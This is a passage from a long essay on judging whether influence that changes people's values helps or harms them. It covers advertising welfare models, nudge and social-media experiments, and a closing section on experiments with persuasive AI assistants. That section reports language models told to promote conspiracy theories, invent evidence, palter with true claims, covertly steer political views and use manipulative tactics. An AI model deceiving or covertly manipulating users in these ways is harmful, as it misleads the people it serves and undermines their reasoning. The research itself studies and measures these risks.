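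Pettigrew's own solution relies on comparing differences. Ana might judge that the value she places on a life of prayer has risen by as much as the gap she once saw between a good job and a mediocre one. With two suitable judgements of this kind, we could put both selves' values on the same scale. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such judgements. But Ana would have to remember how strongly she used to care about her work, and years of hearing the community describe careers as vanity might have altered that memory.

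### The agreement rule

The agreement rule needs no weights or common scale. If Ana's earlier and later selves both rated the community above the career, joining would have been an improvement by both judgements, no matter whose points were larger. If both rated it below the career, joining would have made her worse off.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel develop a form of the agreement rule for choices that depend on how the options are presented. They count one option as better than another only if the person would never choose the second when the first is available, under any relevant way of presenting the choice. Thomas's choice about his operation depends on which danger his doctor stresses, so neither having it nor refusing it counts as better for him. But if he would choose either of them over an expensive herbal remedy whichever danger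 the doctor stressed, both count as better than the remedy.

These comparisons cannot form a cycle. Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If the person were offered all three at once, she would have to choose one. Whichever she chose, the option that beat it would have been available, which contradicts the definition. So as long as she could face all the options together, at least one is unbeaten. There may be many unbeaten options, though, and the rule gives no way to choose among them.

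### Galbraith and Hayek on advertising

Because advertising may change what people want, economists have had to decide whose tastes to use in judging it. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers increasingly create the wants they satisfy, both by advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours, which he called the dependence effect. He thought that a firm that has to persuade people to want a perfume cannot justify making the perfume by pointing out that they want it. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* opens with another author's similar complaint that the market tends too much to "produce wants for goods".

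Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion does not follow. Beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn most of their wants from others. Nobody would want to read a particular novel if its author had not written it, but that doesn't make the novel worthless. Hayek added that no single producer determines what people want, because its advertising is only one influence among many.

Hayek is right that a want can be worth satisfying even if someone else created it. But this does not show that satisfying any particular created want makes people better off, as Parfit's example of an addict with a free supply of his drug illustrates. We still need a way to tell good advertising from bad, and the agreement rule provides one for some cases.

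### Dixit and Norman's model

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman ask whether firms advertise too much if advertising changes tastes. The simplest case of their argument has one firm and one buyer who represents the whole market.

1. The firm charges more than it costs to make another unit. Some unsold units would therefore be worth more to the buyer than they would cost to produce.
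2. Advertising changes the buyer's tastes, so the firm sells more, perhaps at a higher price.
3. To measure the effect on welfare, choose either the old or the new tastes and use them to value what the buyer consumes both with and without the advertising.
4. Add the buyer's gain or loss to the firm's. Payments between them cancel out, which leaves the value of the extra units minus the cost of making them and the cost of the advertising.
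5. Repeat the calculation with the other set of tastes.

For a small increase in advertising, the result is a simple formula.

Change in welfare = change in profit − (quantity sold × rise in price)

The firm counts the higher price on units it would have sold anyway as a gain, but that money comes from the buyer. A profit-maximising firm advertises until another pound spent would add nothing to its profit. If that last pound also raised the price, the formula implies that it reduced welfare. Dixit and Norman conclude that the market produces too much of such advertising even when we judge it by the tastes it creates. They examine both monopolies and markets with several competing firms.

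In an invented example, a firm makes perfume for £4 a bottle and sells 100 bottles at £10 each. After a campaign, it sells 110 at £10.50. The buyer values the extra ten bottles at £98 in total by her old tastes, which put each at less than £10, and at £108 by her new ones. The bottles cost £40 to make, so the gain before subtracting the cost of the campaign is £58 by her old tastes and £68 by her new ones.

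| Cost of campaign | Firm's profit | Welfare by old tastes | Welfare by new tastes | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | +£65 | +£8 | +£18 | Improvement |
| £62 | +£53 | −£4 | +£6 | No verdict |
| £100 | +£15 | −£42 | −£32 | Worse |

The firm would pay for any of these campaigns. The £50 campaign is an improvement even by the buyer's old tastes, because the firm was selling too little perfume before it advertised. The £100 campaign is worse by both her old tastes and her new ones, so we can condemn it without deciding which are more truly hers.

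### Objections to the model

In a 1979 comment, Franklin Fisher and John McGowan object that Dixit and Norman hold the buyer's tastes fixed when they compare different amounts of perfume, so they never compare her satisfaction before the campaign with her satisfaction after it. Advertising might make her enjoy every bottle more, including the 100 she would have bought anyway. If each of those 100 were worth £1 more to her, she would gain £100, and the £100 campaign would leave her and the firm £68 better off together.

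When Pettigrew's rule puts all the weight on the later selves, it values the old life by the old tastes and the new life by the new ones. This comparison requires a common scale, and Dixit and Norman avoid needing one by holding tastes fixed. The comparison is also open to the self-confirmation objection, since a campaign could pass by making the buyer's craving more intense. But a glamorous reputation may make a perfume more enjoyable to wear, and a method that holds tastes fixed cannot count that benefit.

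Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, argues that the result fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose a campaign makes Bea love the perfume but doesn't change Carl's tastes. The higher price leads Carl to buy less, and Bea buys the bottles he gives up. By the tastes people have after the campaign, this is a gain, because Bea values those bottles more than Carl does. Dixit and Norman miss the gain because they assume that the distribution before the campaign was already efficient by those later tastes. The change might not be a gain by Bea's old tastes, so the two standards may disagree about a campaign in a real market even if it looked bad by both with a single buyer.

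Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy question whether tastes change at all. In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), they treat an advertisement as a separate good that people consume with the product and that can make them enjoy it more, as cream can with strawberries. The buyer wants more perfume because she now has the advertisement too, but her underlying preferences haven't changed. An advertisement can also be a bad, such as an irritating television commercial that viewers put up with to watch the programme. Because preferences stay fixed, there is only one standard for judging the result.

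This works well for an advertisement that people enjoy, but it is less convincing for deeper changes. We could say that Ana always rated a life of prayer with the community's teaching at 9, and that her earlier rating of 3 was for prayer without it. That would remove the conflict between her earlier and later selves, but only by describing it so that her earlier self has nothing to object to. Pettigrew rejects a similar approach to choosing, under which a person should choose whatever gives her the values that her later life will best satisfy, because it makes it too easy to abandon her current values.

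### Where agreement runs out

The agreement rule gives no verdict on Ana, because joining the community was a loss by her earlier judgement and a gain by her later one. This does not mean that life in the community and life in her career are equally good. Suppose the community became slightly better, so that her earlier self rated it at 3.5 and her later self at 9.5. Both selves would rate it above the old community. If the old community had been exactly as good as the career, the improved one would have to be better than the career. But her earlier self still rates the career far higher, so the rule still gives no verdict.

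We can sometimes reach a verdict without agreeing on exact weights. Pettigrew suggests that we might represent people who have no precise values by a set of rankings, and count one option as better only if it is better in every ranking. We could treat the weights the same way. If everyone involved thought that Ana's earlier self deserved between half and three-quarters of the weight, the career would win on both calculations. If the range ran from nothing to everything, we would have no verdict.

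The results also depend on which standards we admit. Adding a standard can only remove verdicts, so someone who wants to prevent a verdict need only insist on one more. A man who thinks that women ought to go hungry for their husbands could veto the conclusion that the self-starving woman would be better off eating properly. We would have to exclude his standard, and we would need a reason to think it is wrong. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. Excluding Ana's later judgement because the community produced it would be much harder to defend as a correction of error, and it would decide the case.

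Agreement is not always enough either. In the adoption example, both selves prefer the life that turns out so badly. The agreement rule ignores how strongly each self prefers that life and any change in how much the person values her life overall. This avoids doubtful comparisons between scales, but it also means we could miss a catastrophe that would be obvious on any reasonable scale.

In practice, people are likely to treat the lack of a verdict as a reason to do nothing. Ana's earlier self can block her from joining, and once she has joined, her later self can block an attempt to bring her back. The rule would therefore favour whichever life she was already living, even if she had drifted into it or someone had lied to get her there. If the boy who hates the piano has a veto, he gets no lessons, and if the self-starving woman has one, nobody can call food an improvement because she approves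 of her own hunger. Leaving people alone also leaves them to other influences, such as relatives and advertisers who do not follow the rule. We can reduce this bias by using the rule only to judge benefit, and deciding separately whether to act when it gives no verdict.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

A person who thinks one standard is correct, but does not know which, could treat the choice as a gamble. Suppose an adviser assigns probability p to Ana's earlier judgement being right about both lives, and 1 − p to her later judgement being right. The expected value of the career is then 5 + 3p and that of the community is 9 − 6p. The simple weighting of her two selves gives the same expressions, but the reasoning differs. Here her later self's rating of the career at 5 does count, even if Ana would never come to hold that opinion by staying, because it might be the true value of the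 career.

Evidence should also affect the two approaches differently. If the adviser learns that the community punishes anyone who expresses doubts, he should have less confidence in the later judgement and raise p. But if w represents how much consideration a self is owed because the decision affects her, the discovery may be no reason to reduce the later self's share. For people who think there are no facts about value, it is unclear what p would be the probability of.

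The gamble also requires a common scale for the rival theories. Pettigrew discusses the philosopher Jacob Ross's proposal to set the scale using outcomes on which the theories agree. Theories that disagree about the relative badness of torture and killing might still agree about outcomes in which nobody violates anyone's rights, and two such outcomes of different value would fix the scale. A hedonist and an objective list theorist may have no such pair in common, because they disagree about why even an ordinary happy life is good. The adviser could avoid the problem by following whichever theory he thinks most probable. But he would then make a change he thought 55 per cent likely to be a small improvement and 45 per cent likely to be a disaster.

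### Preferring influence that people can undo

If nobody can say whether a change would be an improvement, it seems sensible to prefer changes that the person can undo. The member could suggest that Ana take a year's leave, keep her savings and go on seeing her old friends. If the life suits her badly, she will have lost a year, whereas she may lose her career for good if he persuades her to resign and give everything away. People can recommend the year's leave without knowing the right value of w or agreeing on it.

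Being free to leave helps Ana less if the influence changes whether she wants to. After a year of communal prayer, she may still have her job and savings but no longer care about her career, and that change in her values might not be reversible. So it matters that she keeps in touch with people outside the community, as well as keeping a bank account. Waiting also has drawbacks. Thomas may not be able to postpone his operation, and nobody should adopt a child on a trial basis. Some goods may even depend on commitment, since a member who is always ready to leave may never form the friendships that would have made her want to stay.

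Reversibility also favors a person's later self over her earlier one, because it gives the later self the final say. In Parfit's example, which Pettigrew retells, a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist signs a document giving the land he will inherit to the peasants who farm it. He expects to lose his ideals, so he arranges that only his wife can cancel the document and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he does ask. If Parfit is right that she should keep her promise, the young man was entitled to make his decision hard to reverse. But he chose the restriction himself, to protect values he already had. If the member made it impossible for Ana to leave, he would be protecting values that she did not yet have and that he wanted her to acquire.

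## Measuring benefit and harm

Ana's ratings are invented, but to find out whether real influence helped or hurt someone, researchers have to compare how she fares with how she would have fared without it. On this counterfactual account, influence harms a person if she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose Ana's satisfaction with her life falls from 8 to 6 in the five years after she joins the community. If her old firm collapsed during that time and staying there would have lowered her satisfaction to 4, joining benefited her even though her life got worse.

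On this account, whether the first member harmed or benefited Ana depends on what would have happened without his visit. If a second member would have recruited her the next day, the first made almost no difference to her life, so he neither harmed nor benefited her, even if he lied. This correctly measures how much his visit changed, but it is a poor way to judge him.

### A control group and a standard

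Nobody can observe how the same person's life goes both with and without an influence, so researchers estimate the missing outcome from a control group of people who did not receive it. If a lottery decides who receives the influence, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how their lives would have gone without it. Suppose 200 people rate their lives at 6 on average. A year later, the 100 who received some advice rate their lives at 6.5, and the 100 who received none rate theirs at 7. The advice seems to have left people's ratings half a point lower than they would have been without it, even though those ratings went up.

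A control group does not settle which standard to use, however. Suppose there are 1,000 women exactly like Ana, and a persuasive member of the community visits a random half of them. All 500 join, and none of the others do. If researchers ask each woman at the end to rate the life she is leading, those who joined give it 9 and the others give it 8, a benefit of one point. If the researchers instead use the ratings the women gave the two lives at the start, life in the community scores 3 and life outside it scores 8, a harm of five points. Neither a better design nor a larger sample would reconcile the two results.

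### Accuracy of belief

When influence changes beliefs about matters of fact, researchers can use truth as the standard. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between a person's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better.

Suppose the member tells Ana that people who leave the community get their savings back, and her confidence in this rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

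| | Error at 0.6 | Error at 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| The claim is false | 0.36 | 0.81 | +0.45 |

She loses three times as much accuracy if the claim is false as she gains if it is true. If q is the probability that the claim is true, the expected change in her error is

−0.15q + 0.45(1 − q) = 0.45 − 0.6q

This is negative, meaning she becomes more accurate, only if q is above 0.75. A recruiter who raised people's confidence in this way on 20 claims, 14 of them true, would leave them less accurate overall, even though most of the claims were true.

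Another advantage of the score is that people cannot improve it, on average, by reporting more or less confidence than they have. But it covers only claims whose truth someone can check, so it cannot assess Ana's love of prayer. Unless researchers weight claims by importance, a mistake about the time of supper also counts as much as a mistake about her savings. Using the score to measure benefit also assumes that accurate beliefs are good for people, which a hedonist may deny.

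### What households would pay for a nudge

Economists often measure a benefit by what a person would pay for it, or by what she would have to receive to give it up. The standard is her own preference when asked. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, applied this measure to home energy reports. These one-page letters compare a household's energy use with that of about 100 neighbours in homes of similar size and suggest ways to save. Opower, which produces the reports, randomly selected half of 19,929 households that bought gas from a utility in New York State and sent them up to four reports in the winter of 2014–15.

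The recipients then made a series of choices between money and four more reports. In one, they could have a $10 cheque, or a $9 cheque and the reports. Anyone who took the reports valued them at $1 or more. In another, they could have a $9 cheque, or a $10 cheque and the reports. Anyone who took the $9 cheque gave up $1 to avoid the reports. The researchers carried out one of each person's choices, picked by lottery, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

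The average household was willing to pay about $2.80 for a second winter of reports, but 34 per cent did not want them even for free, though most of those households were close to indifferent. The reports achieved the utility's goal of reducing gas use, which fell by about 1.1 per cent in the second winter.

The usual way to evaluate such a programme is to compare the value of the energy saved with the cost of running it. This leaves out what households give up to save energy, such as money for insulation, time spent adjusting thermostats and the comfort of a warm room. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, puts these costs at about $2.10 per household in its summary, *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. The reports still increased welfare by $0.77 per household, counting effects on other people. In the final version of their paper,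 Allcott and Kessler (2019) calculate that the usual approach would have overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7.

Even a correct measure of behaviour may not show whether people benefited. Suppose a household uses 100 units of gas at $1 each, and cuts this to 90 after reading a report. If it learned from the report that the last ten units were giving it only $9 worth of comfort, it is $1 better off. But suppose instead that it already knew those units were worth $11 to it, and gave them up only because the report made it feel 20 cents' worth of guilt for every unit it burned. Then it loses $1 on the ten units it gave up and feels $18 worth of guilt about the other 90, so it is $19 worse off. The gas meter would show the same reading in both cases. These figures are invented, but they follow Allcott and Kessler's distinction between a nudge that corrects a mistake and one that acts as a "moral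 tax".

The real reports probably informed people and put some pressure on them. Of those who answered by phone, 73 per cent agreed that the reports gave useful information, and most felt neither proud nor guilty. Heavy gas users were more likely to feel guilty or pressured. Households whose survey reminded them of the comparison with their neighbours valued further reports at $0.69 less than households that weren't reminded, but a difference of that size could well be due to chance.

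All of this assumes that the reports are worth to a household what it would pay for them. Allcott and Kessler defend the assumption on the grounds that the respondents had already received reports for a winter and knew what they were like. They accept that it would fail for people who were badly informed or who did not recognise their own lack of self-control. The assumption is also doubtful when the influence has changed what people care about. If the first reports made a household worry about its rank among its neighbours, it might pay for more reports to relieve that worry.

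### Paying people to leave Facebook

People may also misjudge something they use every day if they have forgotten what life is like without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with the control group, these users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being.

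Leaving Facebook made people feel better but left them less well informed, so whether they were better off depends on the standard used. Economists commonly value a free service by how much people would have to be paid to give it up. After four weeks away, people valued Facebook less than they otherwise would have, and they continued to use it less. The researchers conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users.

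People may have valued Facebook less after a month away because they had overestimated how much they would miss it, in which case the later valuation is the one to trust. Or the month away may have changed their tastes. Then neither valuation is more accurate, and we again have to choose between the preferences of an earlier and a later self. The improvement in well-being supports the first explanation but doesn't establish it, since people can also come to like a new routine.

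Some of the same researchers later ran much larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to stay off the platform for $25 a week. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards, everyone reported how much of the time during the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

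Six weeks without Facebook improved a combined index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041. An effect of 0.06 would move someone at the median to about the 52nd percentile. Psychological interventions in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The finding on polarisation did not recur in 2020, according to PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election*.

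According to app data, people spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps on their phones. The experiment therefore mainly compared Instagram with other apps. Someone who left Instagram and spent the time away from the phone, for example with friends, might have gained more or less.

### Feeling better, and wanting without enjoying

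Questions about how often someone felt happy or anxious measure what a hedonist cares about, but to say how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, she has to apply her own values. If the community changed Ana's values, her answer about life satisfaction reflects her later judgement, while a record of her moods may not.

Moods can also reveal a gap between wanting something and enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that partly separate brain processes produce the two, so an addict may crave a drug more and more without liking it any better. Researchers can look for this gap by recording how strongly someone wants to do something and, while she is doing it, how much she enjoys it. Suppose a man opens a phone game ten times a day and rates his enjoyment at 6 out of 10. After the designers add flashing rewards, he opens it 25 times a day and rates his enjoyment at 5. The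 company might count this as a success, but a hedonist would suspect the change had harmed him.

A desire theorist who simply adds up satisfied wants would have to count creating a want and then satisfying it as a benefit, even if the person enjoys none of it. In Parfit's example, someone gets you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure and then keeps you supplied. But a gap between wanting and enjoying doesn't always indicate harm. A woman training for a marathon may very much want to run on a wet morning because she cares about finishing the race, even though she hates every minute of the run.

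### Regret, approval and disclosure

Researchers can also ask people later whether they are glad of an influence or regret it, and use their answers to judge whether it benefited them. Since people may be glad of whichever life they end up in, researchers also need to ask the control group a matching question. Suppose 90 per cent of people who left their careers to join a community are glad they did, but only 60 per cent of those who were never approached are glad they stayed in their careers. The difference is some evidence that joining was better, but the community might only be better at making people glad of the life they have.

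Another approach is to explain to people how someone influenced them and then ask again. This standard combines their better-informed judgement with their view of the method. It is best to ask about these separately, because a patient might still want the operation but resent how the surgeon described it.

Suppose 80 of 100 patients agree to an operation when the surgeon tells them 90 per cent survive, and 65 of another 100 agree when she tells them 10 per cent die. She then explains to both groups that the figures are equivalent and that the wording can sway people. If 70 patients in each group now want the operation, the explanation has removed the effect of the wording, and 70 is a reasonable estimate of how many want it when they understand the choice. If the numbers stay at 80 and 65, the patients may have found their own reasons for their choices, or the first wording may still be influencing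 them despite the explanation. With only one group, we would see that few patients changed their minds and might wrongly conclude that the wording had not mattered.

Explaining an influence to someone also influences them. A surgeon who explains her choice of words as if she were confessing will probably get more objections than one who explains it as routine. Timing also matters, because a patient who has already had the operation can no longer refuse it and may prefer to think he chose well.

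### How measurements go wrong

Influence can change how a person uses a rating scale as well as how well her life is going. Suppose Ana feels much as she did before she joined a community, but the community teaches that complaining is ungrateful, so she now reports a 9 where she would once have reported a 6. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because only the people who joined received the teaching. Researchers can check for it by asking everyone to rate the same short descriptions of other people's lives. If those who joined rate a fictional woman's life at 8 and the control group rates it at 6, as much as two points of the difference in how the groups rate their own lives may come from how they use the scale. But if the fictional woman prays a great deal, those who joined may rate her life higher because they now value prayer, so the descriptions have to avoid whatever the community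 taught people to value.

People who drop out of a study can distort its results even more. Suppose 100 people join the community and 40 leave unhappy. A researcher surveys the remaining 60, finds an average satisfaction of 8, compared with 7 in the control group, and concludes that joining helped people. If those who left would have averaged 3, the average for everyone who joined is 6, and joining harmed them on average. Allcott and Kessler's data had a related problem, since fewer than a quarter of the households answered their survey. Those who returned the copy enclosed with a report valued further reports at $4.36 on average, while those who answered only a separate follow-up letter valued them at $2.58. People who threw the reports away unopened would never have seen the enclosed copy. The 2020 Facebook experiment reduced the risk of uneven dropout by having the control group deactivate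 for a week, so that both groups took part in a similar study.

A short study may measure an effect that soon fades. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that households used less energy within days of receiving each of their first few home energy reports, but that these reductions then shrank rapidly. A researcher who read the meters only in the first week would have overestimated the savings. A short study can also miss benefits that take time, such as those of piano lessons, which a seven-year-old may not yet appreciate.

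An intervention can move average behavior in the intended direction while making some people worse off. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes a market for sugary drinks with two kinds of customer, those who ignore their health and drink too much and those who are already careful. With invented figures, suppose that 50 inattentive people each drink three cans a week too many, and 50 careful people drink the amount that is best for them. When a warning label is added, the inattentive people ignore it, and the careful people each give up two cans a week that they would have been better off drinking. Average consumption falls by one can a week, which looks like progress, but the label has helped nobody and left 50 people worse off.

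Their experiment suggests that this can happen with real labels. Graphic warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks more than enlarged nutrition facts did, but in the researchers' model they produced less welfare, partly because they had smaller effects on the people who made the worst choices. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, since the researchers estimated each person's mistakes from survey questions about nutrition and self-control. The result is still a good reason to report how many people were made worse off and by how much, as well as the average effect.

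Some of the people harmed may not be in the study. Ana's parents may miss her, and her colleagues may have to take over her work. The calculation for the energy reports included the benefit of lower pollution to other people. Effects on other people are harder to include for Facebook, because people who leave may make it less useful to the friends who stay. Researchers also cannot use an experiment in which scattered individuals leave to predict what would happen if everyone left at once, since people would then have company offline.

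### Which measures to combine

Adding a measure helps little if the influence would distort it in the same way as the others. A community that makes its members devoted will probably raise their approval, reported satisfaction and the price they would demand to leave, so favourable results on all three may be hardly better evidence than one. Devotion alone is less likely to make members more accurate about the community's finances, or to bring them back after some time away.

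To evaluate how the community affected people like Ana, researchers would ideally record what those people valued and how they rated both lives before anyone approached them. They would then choose by lottery whom the member visited. Some years later, they would ask both those visited and those not visited to rate both lives again, test their beliefs about matters such as the savings rules, and ask them at random moments during the day how they felt. They would explain the member's methods to those who had joined and pay for each of them to spend a month elsewhere. They would follow those who left as carefully as those who stayed, and interview their families.

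Suppose that those who joined turned out to know the facts, felt better day to day than the control group, and mostly chose to return after learning how the member had persuaded them. It would then be hard to dismiss their high ratings as the product of the community's teaching, but they would still be worse off by the values they held at the start. The researchers could report both findings, with the number of people who gained and lost by each standard. To combine the findings into a single score, they would have to decide how much weight to give each standard. In the 2018 experiment, for example, leaving Facebook lowered news knowledge and raised happiness, so an average of the two could have shown no effect.

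## What experiments on persuasive AI assistants have measured

Experiments on AI assistants usually measure one or two of the things we would want to know about Ana. In most of them, researchers randomly assign people to a conversation with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and then ask what they believe, choose or feel. Many are designed to measure only whether people changed. Some outcomes make it easier than others to judge whether the change helped or harmed people.

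### Belief in conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and everyone rated their confidence again. An automated fact-checker classified 91 per cent of the theories as false, so nearly everyone who became more confident also became less accurate.

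The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first used a version with almost all its safeguards removed, the second used the ordinary version, and the third used the ordinary version with instructions to rely on accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
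|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was on average about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. But in the first, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

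A move towards a false belief raises the Brier score more than an equal move away from it lowers the score. Someone who was 55 per cent confident in a false theory, the average starting point in the first experiment, would have an error of 0.30. If she moved by the average amount, her error would rise to 0.47 when the model argued for the theory and fall to 0.18 when it argued against it.

People misled by the model liked it better than people who heard the case against their theory did. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 in the other group. They also found it more collaborative and said it told them more they had not heard before. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 for the other group. The results were similar in the second experiment. One reason may be that people had picked theories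 they half believed, so the model supported the views of one group and contradicted those of the other.

This preference may not be general. Across all four experiments combined, counting only conversations in which the model did as instructed, people rated the debunking model 0.23 standard deviations higher. But a company that relied on user ratings from either of the first two experiments would have chosen the instructions that left its users less accurate. People who trusted AI more also shifted their beliefs further in both directions.

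After the last rating, the researchers told participants in the misled group what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points below. One participant was initially 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, then 99 per cent confident after the first conversation and 10 per cent after the second. The participant's agreement at each stage is as weak a guide to whether the change was an improvement as Thomas's contentment with either piece of medical advice. We can call the final drop an improvement only because we have other evidence about the theory. The success of the correction is encouraging, but it came at once and answered the specific claims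 the model had made, whereas someone whom an assistant misleads at home may never hear a correction.

Instructing the model to be accurate cut its misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left its correcting effect almost unchanged. The misleading effect fell partly because the model now failed to argue for the theory in 14.8 per cent of conversations, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the ordinary version's effect, mostly using true claims. It could still mislead people with true claims by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them, which the researchers call paltering.

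In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points, because it mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it had much less effect. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they come to believe.

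### Political opinions and hidden persuasion

Experiments on political opinions measure how much opinions change and leave open whether the change is good, because a fact-checker cannot say which candidate a voter should prefer. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points, and supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. About half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States. The chatbots persuaded people mostly by being polite and offering evidence, and those that could not use facts were far less persuasive.

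In such experiments, people have a conversation with a model whose task is to change their minds. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

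If manipulation is hidden influence, the covert chatbot was the manipulative one, yet the open conversation changed far more minds. We can therefore infer little about whether a method is legitimate from the size of its effect. The result also doesn't show that hiding an argument weakens it. The covert chatbot could make its argument only when the subject came up, so someone who used it for recipes and spreadsheets may have seen little or none of the argument.

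*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain that isolated the effect of hiding a chatbot's purpose. In all three groups, the same chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and only the disclosure differed. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. So a persuader may gain something by hiding the purpose of a single conversation but still achieve much less over eight weeks than someone who openly gets people to listen. The benefit of disclosure may depend on the subject. In a study of conspiracy beliefs reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect.

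Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. He co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), whose survey experiments with 19,145 people found chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On immigration, for example, one group watched an advocate speak for 30 to 60 seconds, while another talked with a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. The chatbot's advantage would be much smaller if people closed the chat window.

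Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar point about the world outside experiments. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models, but he finds no evidence of the large effects the studies would lead us to expect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

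These are good reasons to doubt that an assistant could change a whole country's opinions through hints, though a small effect would be hard to notice from outside. If an assistant persuaded 1 per cent of ten million users to switch to the same side, 100,000 people would change their minds. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each participant already thought, so his experiment measures how far individuals move, not what would happen if one company pushed everyone the same way. Many people also voluntarily ask chatbots for their opinions.

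### Choices among products and investments

Choices are easiest to evaluate when one option is better by any reasonable standard. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, so investors had no financial reason to prefer the worse one. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less.

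The agreement rule gives a clear result here, since the investor's earlier, later and better-informed judgements should all favour the better fund. Disclosure did not reduce the chatbot's influence, even when people understood that a bank with an interest in their choice had provided it. The drawback of the design is that few important decisions include an option that nobody could sensibly want.

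Sabour and colleagues extended this approach in an experiment with 233 participants. They decided themselves which options were harmful, so they could count how many people an assistant steered towards harm. The count is accurate only if their labels are correct. Most people would agree that paying twice as much for the same product is harmful, but they might disagree about whether forgiving an unreliable friend is.

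*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) instead defines manipulation by its process, as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The paper treats this as a harm in itself, and adds a second kind of harm if the manipulation also changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their self-interest. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

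Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided information, and the others talked with the model, which had a covert goal of persuading them to take one side. In half of these conversations, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had the same sort of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, a second model checked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform.

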